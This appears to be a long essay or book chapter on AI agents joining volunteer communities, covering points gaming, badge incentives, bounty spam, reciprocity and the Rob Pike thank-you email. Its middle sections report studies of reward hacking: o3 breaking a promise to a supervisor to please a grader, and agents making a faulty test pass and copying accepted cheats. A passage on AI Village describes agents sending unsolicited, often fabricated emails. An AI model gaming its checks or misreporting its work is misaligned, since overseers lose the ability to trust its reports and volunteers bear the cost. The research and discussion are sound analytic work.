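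In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) looked for posts that judged someone outside the conversation. They had a language model classify 1,500 random posts from Moltbook and 1,500 from PTT, a large Taiwanese forum for people. Excluding gossip about human celebrities, they found such judgements in 13.8% of the PTT posts and 2.3% of the Moltbook posts. More than half of the Moltbook sample was automated traffic about crypto tokens, and without it the agents' rate was 5.3%.

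When agents did gossip, they mostly talked about other agents, and about a fifth of the time about their own human operators. They based 37% of their judgements of other agents on a quotation, screenshot, log or similar record, compared with 9% for people talking about their peers. This difference doesn't necessarily count in the agents' favour, because nearly all of the human gossip in this comparison was about partners and exes, whose behaviour is seldom recorded.

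Humans and agents differed more in their replies. Somebody disputed the original judgement in 65% of human threads and in 21% of agent threads that had a usable reply. When the first reply agreed with the judgement, nobody later disputed it in 84% of agent threads, compared with 45% of human threads. Agent threads were shorter, but the gap remained when Hua and colleagues compared only the same number of opening replies.

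Only 61 agent threads had a usable reply, so the exact figures could easily change. The language model that classified the replies also disagreed fairly often with human checkers. After the researchers corrected for its errors in several ways, human threads were still 1.5 to 3.6 times as likely to contain a challenge. The study examined what agents wrote, not whether they treated the accused agent differently afterwards.

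If the pattern holds elsewhere, agents could accept a false accusation only because the first reply agreed with it. A moderator who hears from five agents that an account is dishonest should therefore ask to see the log before acting.

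## Gaming points, badges and rewards

A reputation score can also mislead because someone has set out to raise it. Gaming means raising a score in ways that do not serve its purpose. Suppose a site gives a badge for editing 80 posts. A member who repairs 80 broken links to earn it is making an honest effort, of the kind the site's designers hoped to encourage. Changing "big" to "large" in 80 posts is gaming. Writing bad posts from a second account and fixing them to earn the badge is fraud, because it works only while moderators believe that two people are involved.

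Moderators can distinguish steering from gaming by asking whether anyone would want the contribution if it earned nothing. Readers would still want the repaired links. Moderators can distinguish gaming from fraud by asking whether the points would still count if everyone knew how the member got them. Many sites' rules would let the pointless edits count, but moderators would cancel the points from the fake posts. Neither test depends on motives, so a moderator can apply both to an agent without deciding whether it "wanted" the badge.

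### How badges change what people do

Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, modelled a member who has a preferred mix of activities, including everything they do away from the site. At each step the member chooses a mix that makes this sum as large as possible:

(value of badges already held) + θ × (expected value of later steps) − (cost of departing from the preferred mix)

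θ is the chance that the member stays for another step. If θ is 0.99, a badge 200 steps away is worth about 13% of its full value, and a badge ten steps away about 90%. The model therefore predicts that people shift their effort towards whatever a badge rewards, and shift it faster as they get close to earning the badge. Anderson and colleagues found this pattern in the activity of several million Stack Overflow users. Near a threshold, people did more of the rewarded activity and spent more time on the site, though some badges had much more effect than others.

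Later work suggests that fewer people respond to badges than those averages imply. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) studied 6,916 people who had earned a badge for voting on 600 questions. About 20% voted much more as they neared the badge, and most of that group almost stopped voting once they had it. More than 40% carried on as before. Part of the apparent surge came from lining up everyone's records on the day they earned the badge. People can earn it only on a day when they vote, and they are more likely to reach 600 on a day when they vote a lot, so the average would peak on that day even if nobody cared about the badge.

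This indifference limits the harm a badly designed badge can do. Perhaps a fifth of members will chase it, at human speed, and most of them will then stop. An agent whose instructions mention the badge will probably chase it too, and may have no reason to stop if its operator told it to collect as many as possible.

### Voting rings, T-shirts and bug bounties

People have gamed Stack Overflow's points for years. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, read 1,697 posts from the forums where members discuss the rules, and found schemes described in 74 of them. In a voting ring, friends upvote one another's posts. In one case, students from one university created dozens of accounts to ask bad questions, answer them with mostly plagiarised text and upvote the posts. Other members made meaningless edits for two points each, or steered a bounty (points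 that an asker offers for a good answer) to a friend. Some answered terrible questions to earn a badge meant for rescuing such questions. Members also targeted rivals by downvoting their posts out of revenge or getting together to close their questions.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues conclude that voting rings are the most common scheme, but the evidence is weak because they found the posts they studied by searching for "voting ring". Their attempt to detect gaming is more informative. They looked for small groups whose members mostly answered one another, and for sudden jumps in a member's score. Stack Overflow had already removed points from around 60–80% of the users they flagged, but often from only one or two members of a suspicious group. Some of the others may have been innocent, since two colleagues who honestly answer each other's questions can look a lot like a ring.

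Rewards from outside a community can cause the same trouble. Every October the cloud company DigitalOcean runs Hacktoberfest, which in 2020 offered a T-shirt for four pull requests to open-source projects. DigitalOcean meant it as an easy way into open source, but some people seemed to care mainly about the shirt, according to *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*. One of them proposed adding the heading "Great Work" to the front page of the project that maintains the HTML standard. InfoQ (2020) quotes a maintainer who, with colleagues, had closed 11 spam pull requests on one project in one day. Each pull request notified 485 people, so the 11 generated more than 5,000 messages.

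Before 3 October, a pull request counted unless a maintainer marked it as spam or invalid. DigitalOcean (2020) announced that from that date it would count only if the project had opted in or a maintainer had labelled it as accepted. Over the whole event, DigitalOcean counted 621,104 pull requests in participating projects. Maintainers merged 166,057 and labelled 9,598, or 1.5%, as spam or invalid. The true share is probably higher, since busy maintainers may close junk without labelling it and the count excludes projects that stayed out. Most participants still don't seem to have been cheating, but a small minority made some of the people the event was supposed to help hate it.

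In April 2019, curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, began offering a bug bounty for reports of security flaws. It paid more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed reports, or about $1,150 each. The maintainers used to confirm over 15% of reports, but in 2025 they confirmed fewer than 5%, as people sent in long, plausible, AI-written accounts of flaws that didn't exist. At $1,150 per confirmed report, one with a 1% chance of being right is worth $11.50 to its sender, and a model can write it in minutes. Some senders presumably believed their chatbot and were careless rather than dishonest. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

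Six weeks later, curl's founder and lead developer, Stenberg (2026), wrote in a weekly email that no reporter had since questioned the lack of a reward. By April the junk reports had stopped, and *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of confirmed reports back at 15–16%. Nearly all reports now involve AI.

Much of the improvement probably came from better models rather than from the end of the bounty. People from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Money also doesn't fully explain the junk reports of 2025, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable rise in reports.

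The maintainers' work didn't shrink either, since reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. For every 100 reports the project received in 2025, at most five described a real vulnerability. Over the same length of time in spring 2026, it would have received about 200, of which about 31 described a real vulnerability and 169 didn't, though many of the 169 identified ordinary bugs. In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month so they could rest, which Stenberg (2026) called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Ending a reward removes one motive for submitting junk, but maintainers still have to read the useful reports.

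### What 500 unremarkable answers earn

An agent can build a high score without a voting ring. Suppose it posts passable answers on a site that uses Stack Overflow's points. (Stack Overflow itself bans generated answers.) The point values for upvotes and accepted answers come from Stack Overflow's help page, and the value for a downvote comes from Stack Internal's rules. The probabilities are invented.

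| What happens to an answer | Chance | Points | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone upvotes it | 30% | +10 | +3.0 |
| The asker accepts it | 10% | +15 | +1.5 |
| Someone downvotes it | 20% | −2 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | +4.1 |

Seven in ten of these answers never get an upvote, and askers accept only one in ten. Yet 500 of them earn about 2,050 points, enough under Stack Overflow's 2009 thresholds to review newcomers' posts and edit anyone's question or answer. An agent with this record could end up judging beginners, many of whom write better answers than it does.

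The agent's score rises as long as more than one vote in six is positive, because it takes five downvotes to cancel one upvote. Mild penalties make sense for people, who might leave after one harsh day, but they let an agent make up for low quality with volume. The score also leaves out the time volunteers spend checking the answers. If they spend ten minutes on each one, 500 answers take them about 83 hours.

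Daily caps have little effect on an agent that spreads out its answers. Stack Overflow's limit of 200 points a day doesn't apply to acceptances or bounties. This agent earns an average of 2.6 points per answer from votes, so it could post about 77 answers a day before the limit affected it. At 60 a day it would earn 156 points from votes and 90 from acceptances, and would pass 2,000 in just over eight days. If it posted all 500 at once and every vote arrived the same day, the cap would cut its total from 2,050 to 950. But a person who writes one excellent answer and gets 40 upvotes in a day loses half of the 400 points, while an agent posting 60 mediocre answers a day would, on average, stay under the cap.

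### Why an agent might do this without being told to

The simplest cause of gaming is the goal the operator sets. An operator might tell an agent to "build standing in this community" and imagine it writing excellent answers. But if an easy question earns 4 points for a minute's work and a hard one earns 12 for twenty minutes, an agent that takes the instruction literally will answer only easy questions. A person might choose the hard one because it is interesting or because nobody else can answer it.

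Training may push agents the same way. Developers train models partly by having an automatic grader score their attempts, so a model can learn either to do what people want or to do what the grader rewards. The two look the same until they conflict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created a conflict by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and another on documents with those preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a task that required them to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish.

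In a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, while the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 9% of the time. In a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model had become much more sensitive to the grader. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents didn't make it less honest. Its behaviour changed when it believed that honesty would score well, even though that copy's documents said the company's leaders preferred the task finished.

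Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

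Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Telling an agent how the scoring works can apparently be enough to start the gaming. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, while only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated without it.

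When agents saw a record showing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, a chat message from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. But when those networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

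Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An operator's choice of model may matter a great deal, but the ranking could change with the task. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

None of these agents posted on a forum or earned a vote from a person. Vaid used only programming problems, planted the first cheat in most experiments, and left honest agents no way to pass. On a volunteer site, an honest agent can earn points by being right, which should reduce the incentive to cheat. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 without safety training, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tried. So a moderator can't use either study to estimate how many agents on a wiki will game its points. But the studies show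 that a model can prioritize the grader over the people it works for, and that agents can learn to cheat by seeing another agent succeed at it. Volunteer sites publish their scoring rules and visibly mark winning posts, so the conditions for both exist there.

### What it would probably look like

Most gaming by agents would probably resemble what people already do. The obvious form is contributing in bulk, as in the 500 answers. Agents may also pick easy tasks, like correcting typos or fixing the small bugs that maintainers label as suitable for beginners. Even if each fix is good, projects keep those tasks partly so that newcomers can learn on them. An agent that clears the list in an afternoon gains credit but leaves the next beginner with nothing to start on.

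Mutual voting could arise without any agreement, so a search for collusion would not detect it. On Stack Overflow for Agents, agents belonging to different people could raise one another's reputation by confirming posts too readily, because they share a model and overlook the same mistakes. If ten such agents each wrote ten posts and confirmed everything the others wrote, the site would gain 900 confirmations, which a reader would take for the results of 900 separate trials.

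AI agents make it easier to claim other people's work because they can reword it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote a Stack Overflow member whose answer had waited five days for a bounty. A new user then posted nearly the same answer with some names changed, and the asker accepted it within minutes. An agent could do something similar by accident if it finds an old answer, rephrases it and leaves out the source. The original author loses the credit either way, so the operator should require the agent to link to whatever it used.

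### Defences, and who pays for them

Caps on points slow down a single account, but they encourage operators to use several, and they take points from popular contributors. On the repair-help site iFixit, a daily cap cancelled about 20% of all the points members had earned, although it affected only about 16% of users. Microsoft's question site limits users to 500 points a day and gives 5 points for an upvote and 75 for an accepted answer. The example answer would earn 9 points there on average, 7.5 of them from acceptance. This rewards satisfying the asker more than impressing other readers, which is an improvement unless the asker is a friend of whoever posted the answer.

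Capping an agent's posts seems better than capping its points. At three answers a day, an agent would need more than five months to post 500, and it could earn points faster only by writing better answers. Few human newcomers post three answers a day, so the cap would hardly affect them. The community would also need a combined cap for all agents.

Delayed rewards are granted only if a contribution is still in place after, say, three months. They make hasty work less rewarding because other people have time to find the errors. But an answer that nobody reads will also last three months, so a site should require some sign that people used it. Waiting is also much harder on a newcomer than on an agent. Someone whose first good answer earns nothing for three months may not come back, while an agent will keep contributing. A site could avoid most of this harm by awarding the first 50 points immediately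 and delaying only those that unlock powers over other people's posts.

Random audits let volunteers check a few contributions closely instead of checking all of them badly. If they audit 5% of the 500 answers, they read 25, which takes about four hours instead of 83. A worthless answer earns 4.1 points on average, so the penalty for getting caught would have to exceed 82 points (4.1 divided by 0.05) for such answers to lose points on average. That is more than twice what a beginner with 40 points has. If auditors wrongly reject one in twenty of the honest answers they audit, a newcomer who writes ten answers has about a 2.5% chance of being penalized unjustly. Volunteers could reduce this risk by auditing agents more often than people and warning people before penalizing them.

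An account with few points also has little to lose, and its operator may be able to replace it easily. Auditors should probably hide a gamed post as well as cancel its points, because many of Vaid's agents copied cheats that the record had labelled as rejected. Vaid suggests testing this, and its effect is still unknown.

Deposits make contributors risk something of their own, but of all these defences they seem the worst for human newcomers. Stack Overflow's bounties work a little like deposits, because the asker gives up between 50 and 500 points, but members gamed them anyway. The bounty drew attention to a question, friends upvoted it, and the asker gained more points from the votes than the bounty had used. At today's values, five upvotes earn back a 50-point bounty. A deposit of points also shuts out anyone who hasn't earned any yet, and exempting new accounts would exempt the very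 accounts an operator can replace. A deposit of money would deter more people, including honest ones. The curl maintainers considered charging a small fee for each report but decided against it, because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with genuine findings would stay away.

Independent verifiers are more promising, provided they really are independent. Suppose a checker misses 39% of errors, as the programmers did in the study of ChatGPT's answers by Kabir and colleagues. Two checkers who make unrelated mistakes would both miss only about 15%, but two copies of the same agent might both miss the full 39%. Requiring confirmation from someone with a different operator and model therefore makes it much harder to earn points for a wrong answer. For code, hidden tests can do some of the checking, and Vaid recommends accepting a submission only after it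 has passed them. The drawback for newcomers is mostly delay, because volunteers tend to look first at work by people they know. Communities could set aside some reviewing time for first contributions.

Giving agents no points removes the direct incentive and protects the value of what people have earned. It does very little harm to human newcomers, apart from those whom moderators mistake for agents. It does give operators a reason to hide their agents, since an undisclosed agent still collects points, but hiding an agent to gain points is fraud and moderators can treat it as such. Operators may also chase rewards that the community doesn't control, such as a T-shirt or a list of merged changes to show an employer. The community can't abolish those, but it can ask the sponsor to let projects opt in, as DigitalOcean eventually did.

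Most volunteer communities would probably do best to give agents no points, limit how much they post, and audit them at random. This puts little burden on human beginners, and nobody has to guess an agent's motives. A site that does reward agents should at least make sure their points don't give them any power over other members.

Operators can prevent much of the trouble before the agent starts. An agent told to "repair broken links in this project's documentation, at most three a week, and stop if there are none left" has far less reason to game anything than one told to "become a top contributor". The operator should leave the score out of the instructions and bar the agent from voting for or verifying the operator's other accounts. The operator should also test the agent first on a task it can't honestly complete. If it fakes success on that test, it isn't ready to work among volunteers.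 An operator who notices that the site's rules reward useless work should tell the moderators before other agents find out.

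## Reciprocity: whether an agent can give and take like a member

Most people who answer a stranger's question online would do it without earning points. Some expect to get help when they need it, and others remember being helped. An agent can give far more help than any of them, but it is less clear whether it can need help or owe it, and so whether it can join the exchange that sustains many of these communities.

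### Why people help strangers

Direct reciprocity means helping someone because that person has helped you or will, as when two maintainers review each other's patches. Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because of how that person has treated others. A forum's regulars might take extra trouble over a question from someone who has answered dozens of other people's questions. Generalised reciprocity means helping any member because you expect some other member to help you when you need it.

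"Buy nothing" groups on Facebook, where neighbours give things away, have made generalised reciprocity a rule. Someone who gives away a pram trusts that another neighbour will some day have the bookcase they need. According to *Community gifting groups on Facebook* (2022), members aren't supposed to offer a gift in return for what they receive, and the groups write down and enforce this norm. The paper also cites research suggesting that some communities of this kind produce less generalised reciprocity than theorists assume.

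The obvious weakness of reciprocity is that people can take without giving. Kollock and Smith (1994) examined how groups on Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, dealt with that temptation without an outside authority. In 1999 the sociologist Peter Kollock argued that going online changes the effort and benefits of helping. An answer may take ten minutes to write, but it can help thousands of people and doesn't run out. A fairly weak motive may therefore be enough, such as the hope of getting help later, recognition, or the satisfaction of having made a difference. Kollock still warned against assuming that easy sharing guarantees cooperation.

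An experiment in *Cooperating through technology* found a similar mixture of motives. People wanted to gain something for themselves, were aware of reputations, acted on their values, and repaid a system that had helped them. They didn't need long-standing ties to cooperate, which suggests an agent could take part from its first day. Repaying the system is harder for an agent, because it would first have to benefit from it.

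### How much members need to know about each other

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, worked out when indirect reciprocity can last among people who rarely meet twice. Let c be the cost of helping, b the benefit to the person helped, and q the chance of knowing another member's record. Helping can survive only if:

q > c/b

In a simplified version of the argument, members help everyone except people they know to have refused others. Let b be the value of help to the person who receives it, c what the helper gives up, and q the chance that a member knows another's record. Over one turn as giver and one as asker, a helper gains b − c. Someone who never helps gives up nothing, but gets help only from members who don't know their record, so they gain b(1 − q) on average. Helping is the better choice when b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q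 > c/b.

If helping takes 10 minutes and saves the other person 40, members who help do better than those who never help only when members know more than a quarter of one another's records of helping. A helper comes out 30 minutes ahead. Someone who never helps comes out 36 minutes ahead if members know one record in ten, but only 20 minutes ahead if they know half.

If an agent's answer takes its operator six seconds, or 0.1 minutes, the threshold drops to 0.0025, so helping is worthwhile even if only one member in 400 knows the agent's record. This is good in one way, because nobody has to reward an agent to keep it helping. But its record then shows much less effort. A person who has answered 100 questions has spent nearly 17 hours on other people, while the agent's operator has spent ten minutes. A member who sees both records and gives the person and the operator ten minutes of help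 each is making a fair return to the person and a very generous one to the operator.

The formula also leaves out the time that volunteers spend checking the agent's answers.

An agent that helps everyone can also weaken members' reason to help each other. Suppose members refuse to answer someone who never helps, and that person turns to an agent whose answer saves them 30 minutes, where a member's would have saved 40. The person loses only 10 minutes by being refused, the same time they would have spent helping someone else. If the agent's answer saves a minutes, the condition for helping to be worthwhile becomes q > c/(b − a), and the right-hand side here is 10/10, or 1. Since q can't exceed 1, even perfect knowledge of everyone's record would no longer leave a member better off for helping. A private chatbot has the same effect, so keeping agents off the forum wouldn't prevent it.

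The figure of 0.25 is not a forecast for a real forum. Under *image scoring*, the rule in Nowak and Sigmund's model, a member's reputation depends on whether they helped, regardless of whom they refused, so turning away a known freeloader damages it. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes later studies in which cooperation under this rule became unstable once people made mistakes, such as meaning to help and failing. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight more complex rules for judging reputations under which cooperation could survive errors. The formula also leaves out the many volunteers who help without expecting anything in return.

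### Mutual aid and charity

The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin popularised the term "mutual aid" in a 1902 book of that name. He argued that animals and people survive by helping one another as well as by competing, and gave examples from herds to medieval guilds. In a 2020 book, also called *Mutual Aid*, the American activist and law professor Dean Spade contrasts it with charity, in which donors decide who deserves help and on what terms. In mutual aid, people who share a problem meet one another's needs and make the decisions together.

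This distinction suggests an argument against treating agents as members. Parties to mutual aid have needs the group can meet. An agent has no such needs, so it can't be a party to mutual aid, however much help it gives.

The claim that every party has needs is too strong if it means current needs. Many moderators of HigherStudyAbroad, the Bangladeshi study-abroad group, have finished their degrees and live overseas. They no longer need visa advice, and Taposhi and colleagues found that their commitment had outlasted any personal stake. They clearly still belong, but they have also been through what the applicants are going through. The founder started the group after moving to the United States in 2010 and noticing that Bangladeshi students, unlike other South Asians, had no networks to guide them. An agent has never been an applicant, so it also fails the weaker test of having once had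 the same needs.

The claim that agents have no needs is also open to question. An agent that can't find the documentation for a library needs an answer, in the ordinary sense of "needs", and a forum can supply one. Stack Overflow for Agents exists for such exchanges. If nobody answers, though, the operator's work is late, but the agent is not harmed as far as anyone knows. That judgement might have to change if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, although a forum about visas could probably do little to meet them.

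A better reply is that the operator is the one who gives and receives. When someone lends a neighbour a van, the lender is the member of the mutual-aid group, and the van is just a means of helping. Suppose an applicant who is waiting for her own visa runs an agent that checks scholarship deadlines for the rest of the group. She gives something useful, she still needs the group's advice, and members can complain to her if the dates are wrong. She is plainly a member who contributes through the agent.

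The reply works less well for a company that runs the same agent in 200 groups to improve a product. The company may benefit from each group, but it doesn't share the members' problem and can't take much part in any group's decisions. It is closer to a donor or a supplier, which is a fine thing to be, and an applicant who gets the right deadline may not care whether the help came from mutual aid or charity. But the company shouldn't expect a say in how the group runs, and the group should be able to set the terms on which it accepts the help.

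### Should an agent's hour earn an hour's credit?

In a time bank, members earn an hour's credit for each hour they spend helping someone and can use it to get an hour of help from any other member. An hour of gardening earns the same credit as an hour of legal advice. Suppose a time bank has 40 members who each give two hours a week, and one of them sets up an agent to translate letters.

If the agent earned credit for every hour it ran, it would earn 168 credits a week, while all the members together earn 80. Its operator would hold about two thirds of each week's new credits. The operator couldn't spend them all, because members supply only 80 hours of help a week. Everyone else would have to compete with the operator for those hours.

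Crediting the agent for the time it saves would be worse. If it takes 30 seconds to translate a letter that would take a person an hour, it would earn 120 credits for each hour it runs.

Crediting only the operator's own time seems fairest. If the operator spends half an hour checking ten letters, the operator earns half an hour, and each recipient uses three minutes of credit. This keeps the time bank's central idea that every credit represents a person's time. It also works for a disabled member who can contribute only by directing an agent, since that member's time counts like anyone else's. The operator could ask to be reimbursed in money for computing costs, as a driver might for petrol.

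But this still causes a problem for a member whose only marketable skill is translation. She used to earn an hour for each letter and spend it on lifts to the hospital. Now nobody will give her an hour for something they can get for three minutes. The other members get translations for less time, but she has to ask for lifts as a favour. These exchanges depend on people having something to give as well as something they need, and an agent that supplies a service for very little in return can leave a member with nothing to give.

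The time bank might reserve some letters for her, especially those where tone matters, or help her find other work that people want. Refusing the agent altogether would protect her but disadvantage everyone who needs a letter translated, some of whom may have very few hours to spare.

### What people do when one of the group is an AI

People might give less to a group if they knew that one member was a machine. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested this in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* with a public goods game, in which the group does best if everyone contributes but each person can gain by holding back.

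Each group had three people and one bot and played ten rounds. In every round, each player received 100 tokens, worth a little money, and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 150 tokens. If one player kept everything while the others gave all they had, that player ended with 212.5 tokens and the others with 112.5 each.

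Some participants saw the fourth player labelled as human and others saw it labelled as AI. It was always a bot, and it followed one of three scripts: give everything, match the group's previous average, or give nothing. After the game, participants chose whether to cooperate with one member of their group in a single two-person game, and rated how acceptable various contributions were.

Among the 236 participants in the final sample, contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, a typical decline for such games. People in the AI-labelled groups gave 0.4 tokens less on average, well within the margin of error, and a formal test indicated that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens. The label made no detectable difference in the two-person game or the ratings either. However, the amounts that people and the rest of their group had given in the previous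 round did predict their contributions. Mutzner and colleagues therefore conclude that people responded to the group's behaviour rather than to the label.

That reading is fair if "behaviour" means the whole group's behaviour. Participants saw only the total after each round, so they couldn't tell what the bot had given. The bot's script made no significant difference, even though a bot that gave everything added 37.5 tokens a round to each player's payoff compared with one that gave nothing. The experiment can't show how people treat an AI when they can see whether it contributes its share.

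Mutzner and colleagues argue that many online communities are similarly opaque. Wikipedia is opaque to someone who reads an article without opening its history, but the editors who maintain the article can see which account made each change, and an agent would need their goodwill.

There are other reasons for caution. The bots couldn't talk or adapt, about 19% of participants doubted what they had been told about their group, and Mutzner and colleagues chose the 5-token limit after registering their plan. People also outnumbered the bots. Mutzner and colleagues cite a finding by Makovi and colleagues that people cooperated less when they thought all their partners were machines, and that only a combination of rewards and punishments eliminated the difference.

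In a discussion, people can see what each participant contributes. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) describes a four-day experiment in November 2026 in which 221 students swapped Thanksgiving memories in nine threads. Three threads had no AI, three had generic agents, and three had agents with invented personas. After every two human comments, one agent could reply. The agents were unlabeled, but the consent form told all the students that AI might take part.

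Without agents, 63% of the students who posted got no reply, compared with 27% with generic agents and 21% with persona agents. Much of this drop was inevitable because the software brought in an agent to reply at regular intervals. Students with generic agents also reported feeling more heard than those without AI (5.1 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale). In both kinds of AI thread, students' own posts covered a wider range of topics.

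Students did not reply to one another more often when agents were present, although they should have if being answered made people more inclined to answer others. On average, each student wrote 0.48 replies to other students without AI, 0.35 with generic agents and 0.50 with persona agents. Students wrote more replies overall with agents present, but the extra ones went to the agents. In the generic threads, nearly half of students' replies were to an agent. Students were also no more likely to post a second time, although Chakraborty and colleagues found that those who got a reply within five minutes usually did.

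There were only three threads of each kind, so one lively conversation could shift these averages. The students were earning course credit and discussing a pleasant subject, so a support group might react differently. The persona agents also wrote 94% of their comments in the first person, often sharing experiences that no agent has had. A forum that wants fewer unanswered posts would do better with a labelled agent that asks questions, and might have it wait a few hours so that people can reply first.

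### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent wrote and sent Rob Pike an email expressing "deep gratitude" for his work. Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8, posted an obscene reply online and added, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, traced the email Pike received to AI Village, a project run by the nonprofit Sage. The project gives agents a computer, a group chat and an open-ended goal, which that day was to do random acts of kindness. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the record of a code change on GitHub. It had already thanked the creators of two other programming languages. About six minutes after logging the address, it recorded the act as complete, having checked that its sent folder had grown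 from 58 messages to 59. The steps Willison published include no check on whether Pike would want the message.

The email met several standards that people usually set for agents. It named the model and the project, told Pike he was dealing with an AI, and praised work he had really done. It also took up very little of his time, as Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, pointed out while conceding that the project should have told its agents sooner not to send unsolicited email. In November the project had reported that its agents sent about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors or fabrications, though most went to addresses that didn't exist.

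A thank-you note matters mainly because a person thought of you and took the trouble to write it. In *Thanks AI!*, Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, described a similar email he received as expressing "an emotion unfelt". The project's staff were the only people who had decided anything, and they hadn't decided to thank Hickey or Pike. An operator who admires Pike could have had an agent look up his work and then personally written him a short, honest note.

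According to *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment*, Pike also complained that AI companies had trained their systems partly on his work "without attribution or compensation". Thanks from a company's product can easily feel like an insult to someone who thinks the company has taken his work.

Willison objects mainly to agents contacting strangers without human review, and thinks people should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. This seems right for private messages, but it would be too strict for places that invite contributions from anyone, such as a project's public list of bugs it wants fixed, because people there have already said what help they would like. AI Village later moved in this direction. It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes AI Village's account of how its agents began building an opt-in prototype after other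 programmers complained.

### What agents take from a community

Even when agents come to help a community, they also take up its volunteers' attention. Students in the Thanksgiving threads spent their replies on agents, and reviewers have to check generated answers.

Agents can also use up the easy tasks that projects keep for newcomers. Maintainers find out whether a newcomer listens to advice by guiding them through one of these tasks. Support groups have a similar path for newcomers. Taposhi and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Wang of a Korean support group where people arrived needing help and slowly became helpers. A recent arrival can usually answer only the simple questions, and an agent can answer those within seconds.

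Suppose a project has 40 beginner tasks a year. Guiding a newcomer through one takes a maintainer an hour, while reviewing an agent's fix takes ten minutes, so giving all 40 to an agent saves about 33 hours. But if one newcomer in twenty would have stayed and given an hour a week, the project loses two regular helpers and 104 hours a year. If only one in a hundred would have stayed, the expected loss is about 21 hours in the first year, and the agent appears to save time overall until later years are counted. Most projects don't know which case applies to them. Casual contributors rarely become regulars, so a maintainer can reasonably prefer the agent.

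AI companies also take text and server capacity. Volunteers wrote much of the text and code that the companies used to train their models, and the companies now sell access to those models. Anyone who believes in reciprocity will probably feel that the companies owe something back.

The companies have a reasonable defence. People who write for Wikipedia or release open-source code give it to everyone, including businesses, and copying a page doesn't leave less of it for others. Such a gift doesn't normally oblige those who benefit most to give something back. Volunteers benefit from the models too, including maintainers who use agents for tedious work.

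But many volunteers chose licences that ask for credit, and few could have guessed that readers would get the content from a chatbot without visiting the site. If fewer people visit, fewer will discover that they can contribute. So the companies probably owe at least attribution and links, and they have good reason to support the sites they draw on, though it is hard to say how much they owe.

Agent operators have a much clearer debt for server capacity, because it runs out. Suppose a teacher pays $600 a year to host a wiki. If agents send half the requests, their operators should cover about $300 or, better still, keep their agents off the site. A hobbyist who runs an agent on a rented model is responsible for the requests the agent sends, but not for how the model's maker got its training data.

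### What a considerate operator would do

An operator should find out what the community wants before offering help. Many projects keep a public list of tasks, which the operator can read without taking up volunteers' time. Where there is no list, the operator can post one example of what the agent would do and wait for a reply. People often don't know what they want until they see it, and a single example mostly solves that problem. If nobody replies, the operator has lost very little.

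Agents should also leave beginner tasks to beginners unless the maintainers say otherwise. This can be hard on users if a bug stays open for months because no beginner takes it. A project could reserve such tasks for beginners for 60 days and then open them to anyone, but let anyone fix security flaws immediately. If a newcomer asks for help, an agent might explain an error message or find the right file, and leave the fix to them. Some newcomers will prefer to have their own agent do the whole task, and a maintainer can't easily stop that. They will learn less, but that is their choice, and at least they are there to answer questions about the result.

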